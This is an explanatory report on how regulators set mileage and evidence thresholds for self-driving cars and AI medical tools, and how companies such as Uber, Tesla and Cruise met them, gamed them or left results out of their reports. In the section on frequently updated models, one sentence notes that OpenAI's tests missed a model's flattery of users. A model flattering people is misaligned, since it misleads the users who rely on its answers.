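Companies considered the mileage requirements too strict, while local officials considered them too weak. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business association, objected in its *Public Comment Letter on revised AV Rules* (2025) that adding a few local roads or changing the hours of operation could require 250,000 miles. The truck developer Kodiak wanted case-by-case decisions instead. San Francisco's transport authority, SFCTA (2025), wrote in response to the first draft that 25,000 miles did not offer "even the barest assurance of public safety". It pointed out that vehicles on the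 Bay Bridge cover more than 50,000 miles in one three-hour morning peak.

Both sides have a point, because the seven categories cover changes of very different sizes. In November 2025, before the new rules, the DMV let Waymo expand from parts of the Bay Area and Los Angeles to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, as CBS News reported. The 2026 testing rules set the same minimum mileage for an expansion of that size as for adding one small town. A better rule would require more miles when the new area differs more from the old one.

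The larger gap is that a new version of the driving software is not among the seven changes. Nor is it on the list of minor updates, such as replacing a stolen licence plate, for which a company must notify the California DMV and pay $70. The DMV had proposed that companies resubmit their safety case within ten business days of any material modification to it, but dropped this after companies said that "material" was unclear and that reporting every change would be a burden. The DMV can still request an updated description, but it would need a reason to do so.

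The DMV could have answered the first complaint better by defining a material change, for example as any change that alters how the car detects people or decides when to brake.

### Miles from other states

Truck companies need 500,000 miles for a first driverless permit in California, and up to 400,000 of them may be driven in other states. A modification requires 250,000 miles, of which up to 200,000 may be driven in other states. Companies must file the same data on failures, crashes and hard braking for out-of-state miles that California requires for miles driven there.

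The out-of-state roads must be the "same" as the intended Californian roads or "comparable" to them. The California DMV defines "same" as identical conditions, including road type, lanes, speeds, weather and traffic. Comparable conditions are "sufficiently similar in key aspects" to show that the truck can operate safely in California. The department looks for similar road types, speeds, lane use, climate, signs and markings, and judges the evidence itself.

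This test covers the right factors but leaves a lot to the official's judgment. A Texan interstate may match a Californian freeway in lanes and speed limit but have half the traffic. The requirement to drive the remaining 100,000 miles in California is a useful check, because far more failures there than in Texas would show that the roads were not comparable.

Makers of light vehicles must drive all their minimum miles in California and can submit results from elsewhere only as extra evidence. The California DMV justifies this by the complexity of places such as San Francisco, where light vehicles use city-centre and local streets. That argument works for San Francisco but is less convincing for a quiet suburb of Sacramento, which may have more in common with a suburb of Las Vegas.

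### How much an old record is worth in a new place

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses the conservative Bayesian approach to give partial credit to evidence from before a change. Regulators and engineers often either accept such evidence in full or discard it.

In one example, a car has driven through a winter in one city and will now drive there in summer. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in no more than one traffic scenario in 1,000. The assessor starts out 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that it is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. The belief about summer is based on data on the conditions, which show that difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving but only 9% of summer driving.

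Given those beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones, so each winter scenario counts for roughly an eighth of a summer one.

The assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that summer is worse than winter. More winter driving can't remove that doubt, so it eventually stops helping.

The method is most useful when a system moves somewhere easier. Waymo's figures for human drivers put the injury crash rate in San Francisco at more than three times the rate in Phoenix, so an assessor could hardly assume that San Francisco was at least as safe. Crash-free miles in San Francisco would be much better evidence for Phoenix than crash-free miles in Phoenix would be for San Francisco. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also assume the car itself is unchanged and leave software updates to future work.

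### Models that change every few weeks

AI developers often update their models before anyone has finished studying the last version. If every update reset the record, some trials could never progress. For example, if Nolla's acne pilot in Utah treated 500 patients between updates and had to start again after each one, a physician would review every prescription indefinitely. But if updates never affected the record, physicians might be checking only a weekly sample from a model that nobody had reviewed closely.

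A reasonable compromise is to compare each new version with the old one on the same saved cases. If the new version does no worse on any of 1,000 past prescription requests, the rule of three suggests that it is worse on at most 0.3% of similar requests. This comparison is inexpensive enough to repeat for every update. It would miss anything the saved cases do not measure, as OpenAI's tests missed flattery. The developer should therefore also release the new version to a small share of users first. A new underlying model, a new group of patients or a new task should return the trial to an earlier stage.

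American medical device rules already distinguish between changes in a similar way. During a trial, a sponsor can make some design changes without prior approval and notify the FDA within five days, if the changes respond to information gathered during the trial and do not significantly alter the design. For devices on sale, Congress in 2022 allowed the FDA to approve in advance a plan that states which changes the developer expects to make and how it will test them. Trials of frequently updated AI could use the same kind of plan, because it defines what counts as a small change before the developer has a particular update to defend.

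### What one accident does to the figures

An accident changes the calculation even when the system stays the same. The rule of three applies only to a clean record. For a record with accidents, let *m* be the number that a car would have on average over the distance driven. The chance of having none is e⁻ᵐ, and the chance of having exactly one is *m*e⁻ᵐ. If the car has had one accident, the 95% limit is the value of *m* at which one or none would happen only 5% of the time:

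e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*) = 0.05

This gives *m* ≈ 4.7, so the highest plausible accident rate rises from 3.0/*n* to 4.7/*n*. With two accidents, the equation gains a term:

e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m* + *m*²/2) = 0.05

The limit is then 6.3/*n*. The last column below applies the same figures to deaths, using the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles from Kalra and Paddock.

| Events in the record | Limit | Highest plausible rate after 50,000 miles | Miles needed to rule out a death rate worse than the human one |
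|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | one per 16,700 miles | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | one per 10,500 miles | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | one per 7,900 miles | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | one per 6,400 miles | 711 million |

By this arithmetic, one accident sets the record back but does not erase it. A car that injures someone during its first 50,000 miles needs about 29,000 more injury-free miles to reach the limit that a clean record would have given it, compared with 50,000 if it had to start again from zero.

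The calculation is too optimistic when the accident contradicts the reason for trusting the car, as any mishap does in confidence bootstrapping. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that confidence can grow again after a failure if the assessor has also stated how likely various higher failure rates are. An assessor who has stated too little may have to conclude from one failure that the software is almost completely unreliable. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that each additional failure can greatly increase the amount of failure-free operation needed before confidence grows.

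The kind of failure also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor that either lets the car continue or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. In their example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor makes no more than about one error in 9 billion decisions. The monitor makes one error after about 900 billion correct decisions, and Salako and Muhammad calculate how many more correct decisions would restore 95% confidence.

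| What the assessor takes into account | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| One error of an unknown kind | about 10 billion |
| Which kind of error it was, with a minimum rate assumed for each kind | about 10 trillion |
| Which kind of error it was, with no minimum assumed for each kind | no number is enough |

The last result occurs because, without a minimum for each kind of error, the assessor's beliefs allow for a good monitor that never makes this kind. Seeing the error once rules out that monitor, and the most cautious explanation is then a much worse monitor.

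These are worst cases, so a real assessor with more evidence could recover confidence sooner, but they still give regulators good reason to ask what kind of failure occurred as well as how many there were. When nothing has failed, the missing detail makes no difference. Salako and Muhammad add that their results apply only between significant software updates.

### Striking a repaired fault from the record

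Suppose a car injures one person in its first million miles, and engineers find the fault and repair it. The company may argue that the accident should no longer count, because the repaired car would not have caused it. The highest plausible rate is 4.7 injuries per million miles if the accident stays in the record, but falls to 3.0 if the company removes the accident and keeps the miles.

The company can fairly object if a fault it has really fixed counts against it forever. But a repair can fail or introduce another fault, and the accident also showed that the company's earlier tests had let a dangerous fault through. Removing only the accident from the record is also inconsistent, because a repair that changes the car enough to disregard the accident changes it enough to disregard the earlier million miles too.

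Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software* (1997) that treating a repaired system as completely new is not always cautious enough. Unlike a truly new program, the repaired one comes from a team whose last version failed.

Repeatedly resetting the record also makes it easier to pass by luck. A car whose accident rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of completing the required distance without an accident. If its maker starts again after every accident and the repairs don't lower that rate, the car has a 51% chance of passing within 14 attempts. A regulator should therefore see every attempt.

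The fairest approach is to count both the accident and the miles in the overall accident rate and consider evidence about the repair separately. The company could reproduce the crash in simulation with the old software, then show that the new software avoids it and a few hundred variations of it. That would be a good reason to let testing resume, even though the overall accident rate would still be higher than before the crash.

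### Permission to start again

When the FDA stops a drug trial with a clinical hold, the sponsor must correct the problem and wait for the agency to agree that the trial can resume. The FDA has 30 days to answer the sponsor's complete response. If it doesn't answer, the trial stays on hold, even though a new trial can begin without an answer from the agency.

In February 2021 the company bluebird bio paused trials of a gene therapy for sickle cell disease because a patient treated more than five years earlier had developed leukaemia, and the FDA imposed a hold. The company examined the cancer cells and found that the therapy had inserted its gene at a place with no known role in that leukaemia. This was enough for the FDA to lift the hold in June, but the agency still took past leukaemia cases into account when it approved the therapy in 2023. It required its most prominent kind of warning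 about blood cancer because two patients given an earlier version had developed leukaemia.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023. A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV also objected to what Cruise had told it about the crash. Cruise changed the software in 950 cars, but the DMV would not restore the permits until Cruise had completed a set of steps to the department's satisfaction. Cruise never got them back, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

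The 2026 rules let the DMV suspend a testing permit immediately if the tests pose an imminent hazard, and otherwise after 15 days' notice. Testing cannot resume until the company has described how it has addressed the deficiencies. To get a lesser restriction lifted, such as a smaller testing area or a required safety driver, the company must submit data that satisfy the DMV.

Neither rule requires new miles, so a company whose permit was suspended after a crash might not have to drive any before resuming, while a company that wants to start driving on Sundays must drive at least 25,000. The DMV can ask for more, and a good investigation may be better evidence than 25,000 uneventful miles. Still, a period with a safety driver aboard would be a sensible default after a suspension, because it would test the repair without relying on the company's description of it.

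In December 2024, two of Amazon's delivery drones crashed in rain at a test site in Oregon. Bloomberg reported that, according to federal investigators' documents, faulty sensor readings had caused the software to register the drones as landed and cut their power in mid-air. A recent software update had made such readings more likely. Amazon stopped its drone deliveries in Texas and Arizona the following month and resumed them about two months later, after changing the system that measures altitude and getting the FAA's approval. It said the main reason for the pause was not the crashes but dust in Arizona, which could also interfere with the sensor. Amazon was already delivering to customers by drone when the crashes happened, but it was still testing the drones in bad weather, so it discovered the fault at a test site rather than during a delivery.

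## How have developers met or avoided thresholds by choosing what is counted?

A developer that restarts its tests often enough can pass a threshold by luck. It can also improve its chances without changing the car, by influencing what counts as a self-driving car, a test mile or a failure. Much of this is legal, because a company that takes advantage of a loosely written rule isn't deceiving the regulator unless it states something false or hides something it had to report. The remedy for a loose rule is usually a better rule.

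### Uber's cars in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos with an employee at the wheel. Twenty other companies had California testing permits, but Uber had not applied for one. The DMV wrote to Uber the same day, ordering it to "cease the operations" until it had a permit, according to Reuters' *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016).

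Uber refused, saying that its cars needed a person to monitor them continuously. State law exempted driver-assistance systems that could not drive without a person's active control or monitoring. The broadcaster DW reported that Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving work, compared the cars to Teslas.

Under this argument, every early test car would be exempt from the rule, because they all need someone to monitor them. No company would ever need a permit to test with a safety driver, but California had created a permit for exactly that.

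Reuters' *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016) describes a second refusal on 16 December. That day the California Attorney General's *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber* (2016) told the company to remove the cars immediately. The DMV finally stopped the tests on narrower grounds. Thanawala's *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* (2016) reports that the department moved to revoke the registrations of 16 cars because Uber had not marked them as test vehicles. No court ruled on whether the cars were autonomous.

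Uber launched the service publicly and explained its legal reasoning, so it had not deceived anyone. But it kept the cars on the street after the regulator had told it to stop, which goes further than using a loophole. The permit was not hard to get. KQED's *Uber to State We've Pulled Self-Driving Cars From S.F. Streets* quotes the DMV's director as writing that the department was "committed to assisting Uber", and Uber obtained a permit the following March. Uber returned to driverless testing in the Bay Area in November 2026 (Maxwell, 2026, *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*), with its partner Nuro holding the permits.

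### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla has used a similar classification for much longer and with more success. Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from the standards organisation SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the car monitors the road and the person takes over when asked. At Level 4, it needs no human driver in the conditions it was designed for, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere. California's testing rules start at Level 3, and Tesla classifies the "Full Self-Driving" software it sells to customers as Level 2.

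Tesla owners can drive around California with the company's driving software switched on while Tesla officially does no testing there. Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) found that Tesla had logged only 562 test miles with the state since 2016, and none since 2019. That total is about 1% of what it would need for a driverless testing permit.

In July 2025, Tesla began selling rides in the Bay Area in cars whose human drivers use its driving software. According to San Jose Inside's *Tesla's Bay Area Employees-only 'Robotaxi' Rollout in Bay Area Has Human Driver*, the DMV said Tesla's testing permit did not cover a commercial passenger service, and Tesla's permit for ordinary chauffeured rides prohibited autonomous operation. The service was therefore lawful only if the cars did not count as autonomous.

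Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the slow progress as caution, telling investors that the company is "paranoid about safety". He has also blamed California's long approval process. Tesla told the DMV that it questioned the need for minimum mileages and for testing on the state's own roads. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the DMV, told Reuters that regulators are ready but Tesla is not.

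Tesla's position had not changed much by late 2026. On 23 October, Tesla Robotaxi LLC had a permit to test with a safety driver (California DMV, 2026), but it was not on the 5 November lists of companies allowed to test without one or to deploy. Earlier in the year, the DMV told InsideEVs that it had received no new application from Tesla for driverless testing.

Treating driver assistance separately makes sense because millions of ordinary cars can keep their lane and distance, and their owners should not need a testing permit. But as a Level 2 system improves, its driver has less to do and is more tempted to stop watching, which is the same problem safety drivers have in test cars. California requires safety drivers to have special training and a good driving record, while a Tesla owner needs only a licence.

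The DMV did accuse Tesla of misleading customers about what its software could do, but that is a separate question from whether Tesla classified the software correctly. An administrative judge agreed in December 2025 that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had misled customers, and Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California.

### Deciding from what the car does

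The California DMV told a state senator in January 2022 that it was reconsidering whether Tesla's software fell outside its rules, and mentioned federal investigations and videos of dangerous use. Its 2026 rules now allow officials to consider that kind of evidence when deciding whether a vehicle reaches Level 3 or above. The department "may rely on any relevant information", including the manufacturer's demonstrations, reports from other regulators, and media sources.

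The new definition also covers a vehicle "designed with the goal of" operating at those levels, and a vehicle counts even if a person is aboard to monitor it. Uber's 2016 argument would fail for both reasons. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) shows that the department also deleted an explicit exemption for driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision.

Level 2 systems remain outside the definition, so this does not make every Tesla an autonomous test vehicle. But Musk has said for years that the same software will eventually drive unsupervised, and an official could now cite such statements as evidence of the software's design goal. The rule allows, but does not require, the department to look beyond a company's label.

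### Chatbots sold as wellness products

American medical device law also depends on what a product is for, which the FDA judges largely from the company's claims. The law exempts software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. A company must therefore satisfy the FDA before selling a chatbot advertised as a treatment for depression, but generally not before selling one advertised as help with stress and low mood, even if a user would type the same messages into both.

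About 1.5 million people used Woebot, a chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, without the FDA ever authorising it. The company that made it had also tried to develop a treatment that the FDA would authorise. When the company closed the app in June 2025, its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the closure was largely due to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Competitors that made only wellness claims did not have that expense.

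Sellers of wellness chatbots can point out that many people cannot find or afford a therapist, and that nobody demands a clinical trial of a self-help book. This is a fair defence of a program that suggests breathing exercises, but a much weaker one for a program that responds to what a suicidal teenager tells it, which a book cannot do.

In November 2025 the FDA asked its outside advisers what evidence it should require for mental-health devices that use generative AI. It had not authorised any such devices. In August, Illinois had barred companies from offering therapy by AI. The state's definition of therapy includes services meant to improve someone's mental health, so companies get less protection there from labelling a product as wellness.

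The FDA could also copy California's approach to cars and look at how people use a product. If one conversation in five is about symptoms of an illness, the product has a medical use, however it is advertised. The developer could find this out from a few hundred volunteers before a trial.

### From San Francisco to Tempe

A developer that dislikes one regulator's rules can move its tests to another jurisdiction. The day after Uber stopped its San Francisco tests, it sent the cars to Arizona by truck. Governor Doug Ducey had publicly invited the company and contrasted his state with California, which he described as over-regulated. The move was lawful, and Arizona required neither a special permit for tests with a safety driver nor reports on how the cars performed.

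On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents for the federal government, published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched between a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded her previous movements, so it never calculated that she was crossing the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. They had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre, to prevent false alarms from causing violent braking, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving.

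All of this left the safety driver as the main protection, and she was watching a programme on her phone. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and managers rarely checked the recordings from the cars' driver-facing cameras.

The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of drivers as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing and explain how they would manage the risks, including inattentive drivers.

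Ducey suspended Uber's permission to test eight days after the crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

There is little evidence that California's permit would have saved Herzberg. California did not then require any minimum mileage before supervised tests, and a driver could be distracted by her phone in either state. But California did require companies to report how often their drivers took over. The New York Times reported after the crash that Uber's cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona, while Waymo was averaging about 5,600 miles between reported disengagements in California. The two companies may have counted differently, but the gap was so large that an official might well have asked Uber why one driver per car was enough.

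In August 2026 Nevada approved three companies to sell rides in fully autonomous cars in and around Las Vegas, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). Tesla may run up to 5,000 cars in the first year of its permit, and Waymo up to 1,000. Waymo had by far the longest published driverless record of the three, so Nevada did not set these limits in proportion to experience. Tesla did nothing improper by accepting the higher limit.

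### Easy miles

A developer can also meet a mileage requirement on roads where little happens. In 2017 Kyle Vogt, who then ran Cruise, published a comparison of the company's test driving in San Francisco and the Phoenix suburbs. For every 1,000 automated miles, its cars encountered 270 emergency vehicles in San Francisco and 6 around Phoenix. Vogt had an interest in making Cruise's city miles look more valuable than other companies' suburban miles, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

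Suppose a car crashes about once every 5,000 miles on difficult streets and once every million miles on easy ones. Its chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash depends almost entirely on which streets it drives on.

| Easy miles | Difficult miles | Chance of no crash |
|---|---|---|
| 49,000 | 1,000 | 78% |
| 45,000 | 5,000 | 35% |
| 25,000 | 25,000 | under 1% |

Tesla's published safety figures are an example of the same problem, though the company did not use them to obtain a permit. For years it compared crashes per mile driven on Autopilot, which drivers used mostly on highways, to the American average for all roads. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, found that most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared once he adjusted for road type. Tesla later began publishing separate figures for highways and other roads.

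Developers can fairly reply that a new car ought to start on easy roads, and a company that wants permission to drive only on those roads should be able to rely on miles from them. The DMV's November list shows several permits limited in this way. WeRide may test driverless cars only in San Jose and Santa Clara, in daytime, and Mercedes-Benz may deploy its system only on certain freeways and highways, in daytime and at up to 40 miles per hour. The problem arises when a company uses miles from easy roads to seek permission to drive on harder ones.

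California addresses this by requiring test miles to come from throughout the operational design domain, and California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* extends that rule to the driverless miles needed for deployment. A company that wants to drive in the city therefore cannot rely on a record with no city driving, but the record in the first row of the table might still be enough. The DMV could close most of the gap by requiring companies to report mileage for each type of road, by day and by night, and setting a minimum for the most difficult conditions.

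The California DMV will have some means of noticing when a company's record is concentrated in a few places, because its reporting rules require coordinates to four decimal places, or about 11 metres, for every system failure and hard-braking event. If all of a company's events come from two suburban boulevards, officials can ask how often its cars drove anywhere else.

### Which takeovers counted

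From 2014, California required companies to report disengagements every year, including cases where the technology failed and cases where safe operation required the safety driver to take control. Companies decided for themselves which takeovers had been necessary for safety.

Google used simulation to help decide which driver takeovers to count. After a driver took over, its engineers replayed the event in a simulator to see what the car would have done alone. Its first report, published in 2015, covered 424,331 miles and listed 341 disengagements. In 69 of them a driver had taken over for safety, and in 13 of those the simulated car hit something. Google did not report many other takeovers that it judged to be unrelated to safety. The method was sensible, and Google described it openly, but the count depended on the company's own simulator and judgement.

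Apple's report for 2018 shows how much the definition of a disengagement mattered. Its cars disengaged about once every 1.1 miles by the broad count. Apple told the DMV that it had since started counting only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, and had recorded 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. Most of the difference surely came from leaving out takeovers that Apple considered unimportant, though better software may explain part of it. Apple gave the DMV both figures, so it did not conceal the change.

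In 2018 Francesca Favarò and colleagues, then at San José State University, found that companies described and categorised their disengagements so differently that they were hard to compare. The companies' reports still had some value for studying causes. Subho Banerjee and colleagues at the University of Illinois examined 5,328 disengagements from several companies and attributed 64% to the machine-learning system.

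Journalists and analysts mostly ignored such warnings and ranked companies by miles per disengagement. Baidu, the Chinese technology company, came first for 2019 with one disengagement every 18,050 miles, ahead of Waymo's 13,219. Baidu's figure for the previous year was 206 miles. Its cars may have become much better or driven easier routes, or its staff may have reported fewer takeovers, but the ranking gave no way to tell which. Baidu's 2019 result also came from only six disengagements in 108,300 miles, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles. Even an honest count could not show that Baidu was ahead of Waymo.

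The rankings also gave a company that wanted a low number a reason to discourage its safety drivers from taking over early, which is what they should do when in doubt. Movemnt's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024* explains that the reports left out simulation, tests in other states and any testing below Level 3, so a company could also find its faults there first. The DMV warned in its February 2026 release, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies, but it made such comparisons almost inevitable by publishing the reports every year in a form that anyone could rank.

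### System failures instead

California dropped the measure two months later. The state's DMV said disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine takeovers. The industry had opposed expanding the reporting and proposed its narrower replacement, which covers only takeovers prompted by a system failure.

In some ways these rules leave developers less freedom. Developers must report every month on a standard template, even if they have nothing to report, and give the time, place and cause of each failure in language a non-technical reader can understand. Apple could not easily have switched definitions under these rules.

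But companies have more room for judgement on the most important question, which is whether a bad driving decision counts as a system failure. Suppose a car starts to turn across the path of an oncoming bus and the safety driver brakes, though the sensors and software are running normally. Under the old rule, the company had to report this because safety required the takeover. Under the new one, it can argue that the car made a bad decision but nothing malfunctioned. Uber's software in Tempe had this kind of fault, since it failed to handle a situation its engineers had not planned for. If the same thing happened today but the safety driver looked up and braked in time, the company could claim that there was no system failure to report.

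The DMV has a good answer to that claim in the regulations, which count any situation in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited". The template's list of causes also includes construction and the actions of other road users, which would make little sense if only broken parts counted. The department should say outright that a dangerous driving decision is a system failure. Until it does, a cautious company will report the bus and again look worse than a less cautious one, which may not report it.

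The definition of hard braking became narrower in a similar way. Companies must report hard braking only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, and only when the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second. The California DMV says this avoids over-reporting harmless manoeuvres. The definition also excludes every emergency stop on residential streets with a 25-mile-per-hour limit, where a child is most likely to run into the road.

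An audit would limit the room for judgement without bringing back the old rankings. If companies logged every takeover, officials could check a random sample of those left out of the reports. Suppose safety drivers took over 2,000 times in a year and the company reported 25 failures. If officials checked 60 of the other 1,975 takeovers and agreed with the company every time, then by the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 5%, or about 100 unreported failures. Checking 240 would lower that limit to about 25, as many as the company reported.

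## How have unfavourable results been hidden or left out?

An audit can find failures that a company chose not to count. A company may also know that something went wrong and leave it out of what it tells the regulator. Cruise did this in October 2023, and official documents record what each agency was told and when.

### The Cruise crash

A Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her. Cruise later explained that its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so instead of staying where it was, the car pulled over, reaching 7 miles per hour.

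Cruise could fairly blame the collision on the human driver who had hit the woman first, but the dragging was a failure of Cruise's own system. An official who did not know about the dragging might have concluded that Cruise's car had done well.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. They included some of the people who gave the briefings.

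| Agency | What Cruise told it on 3 October | When it got the full account | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Showed a video that, according to the DMV, ended at the first stop | 13 October, after another agency had mentioned the dragging | Suspended driverless permits |
| NHTSA | Supplied the full video but left the dragging out of the written report | 3 November, in a corrected report | $1.5 million |
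| California Public Utilities Commission | Said that the car stopped immediately and contacted remote staff | 19 October | $112,500 |

The DMV's version comes from the suspension order it sent to Cruise (California DMV, 2023). Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had played, or tried to play, the full video at their briefings, and that poor internet connections had probably disrupted it at three of them. The firm could not establish which video the DMV saw. It interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators.

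Accounts of how Cruise briefed the California Public Utilities Commission also conflict. Cruise employees recalled that the commission had declined an offer to see the full video, but the analyst who took Cruise's call wrote in her declaration that the company's representative neither showed her any footage nor offered to. The commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) also objected to a blog post in which Cruise claimed to have "proactively shared information" with regulators. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the commission fined Cruise the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it had waited for a full account.

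Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead officials at the briefings. Staff had planned to show the video without commentary and answer questions. According to Fortune (2024), the firm still criticised the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure.

NHTSA's form asks for a description of what happened after a crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise left out the dragging on 3 October and again in its ten-day report on 11 October. A bad connection may explain what happened in a meeting, but it does not explain these omissions from written reports. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, states that in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation.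 Cruise paid $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it kept to the terms for three years.

The three payments came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company owned by General Motors. Losing the permits harmed the company far more. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists misrepresentation of safety information among the grounds for the suspension, so the company's silence contributed to a loss that the crash alone might not have caused.

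A regulator could remedy this by requiring the vehicle's logs and the complete recording of any injury crash, from shortly before the impact until someone recovers the car. Somebody would also have to compare the recording with the written report, since NHTSA had the video within a day but the written account stayed wrong for a month.

Regulators have partly addressed this. The California Public Utilities Commission (2024) now requires robotaxi companies to report incidents trip by trip, including cars that get stuck. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise required the company to report its mileage by postal district, its software updates and the safety measures it used to decide whether to expand. Cruise also checked its old crash reports and found four more that needed further detail. It is unknown whether the new requirements would have made Cruise report honestly, because General Motors gave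 up on the robotaxi business less than three months after the settlement.

### Animal studies in investigator brochures

An ethics board reviewing an early drug trial relies heavily on the investigator brochure, the sponsor's summary of what is known about the drug. *Preclinical efficacy studies in investigator brochures* (Wieschowski, Chin and colleagues, 2018) examined 109 brochures from three German ethics boards. The brochures described 708 animal studies of whether a drug worked.

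A good animal study assigns animals to treatment at random, so that the healthier ones do not all get the drug. The person who measures the results should also not know which animals got it. Only 4% of the 708 descriptions mentioned random assignment, and none mentioned this kind of blinding. Only 11% cited a published report that a reviewer could look up.

About 90% of the studies showed an effect, and 6% (43 studies) showed none. In 82% of the brochures, every study was positive.

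Even an effective drug will fail some small animal tests by chance, and the typical group in these studies had eight animals. If all 708 studies had tested drugs that really worked, and each had an 80% chance of showing it, about 140 should still have found no effect. Only 43 were reported as finding none, which is suspiciously few, although the comparison is rough because the brochures described about half of the results only in words.

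Wieschowski and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors had left out bad results or had run studies that were likely to give good ones. They also considered whether only drugs with consistently good results had reached human trials, but thought this improbable. Some safeguards that seemed to be missing from the studies had only been left out of the summaries. Of the 80 studies with a published report, 28% mentioned random assignment in that report.

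An ethics board cannot make these distinctions from the brochure. *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials*, a survey of 148 American board chairs, found that 91% thought their board did a very good or excellent job of weighing risks and benefits, but more than a third did not feel very prepared for key parts of that work.

Macleod (2018), in *Learning lessons from MVA85A, a failed booster vaccine for BCG*, points out that animal safety studies must follow formal laboratory standards, while studies of whether a drug works need not. This matters because a board can accept a given risk only if the drug has a fair chance of helping someone. *The bench is closer to the bedside than we think* cites a conservative estimate that one in six animal experiments on stroke goes unpublished, which makes treatments look about 30% more effective than they are.

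Wieschowski and colleagues suggest that brochures could include only studies that researchers had registered in advance. Registration creates a public record of a study before anyone knows its results, so a reviewer can ask what happened to the study.

Experience with human trials suggests that advance registration works, at least in part. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their trials and say in advance what they would measure, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over those years, including the standard of ordinary treatment, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

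A registry also needs enforcement. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at Oxford found in 2020 that only 41% of trials covered by an American reporting law had their results posted within the one-year deadline. Registries for animal studies exist, but most researchers are not required to use them.

### The MVA85A dispute

The argument over MVA85A, a tuberculosis vaccine, shows what can happen when nobody has registered an animal study. Helen McShane's group at Oxford developed it to strengthen the protection that infants get from BCG, the existing vaccine. The booster did not work in a South African trial that began in 2009 and enrolled about 2,800 infants. *MVA85A vaccine as a booster to BCG for prevention of tuberculosis*, a 2019 review by Kashangura, Jullien and colleagues, concluded that it was safe but not effective.

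Before that trial, scientists at the government laboratories at Porton Down had tested the booster vaccine on macaques, which they then exposed to tuberculosis. The Independent's *Oxford University scientists gave hundreds of babies a trial TB vaccine* reports that two of the six monkeys given only BCG died, and that the scientists had to put down five of the six also given the booster. With groups this small, a gap at least this unfavourable would occur about one time in eight even if the booster made no difference. The result was a reason to investigate further, but it did not show that the booster was harmful.

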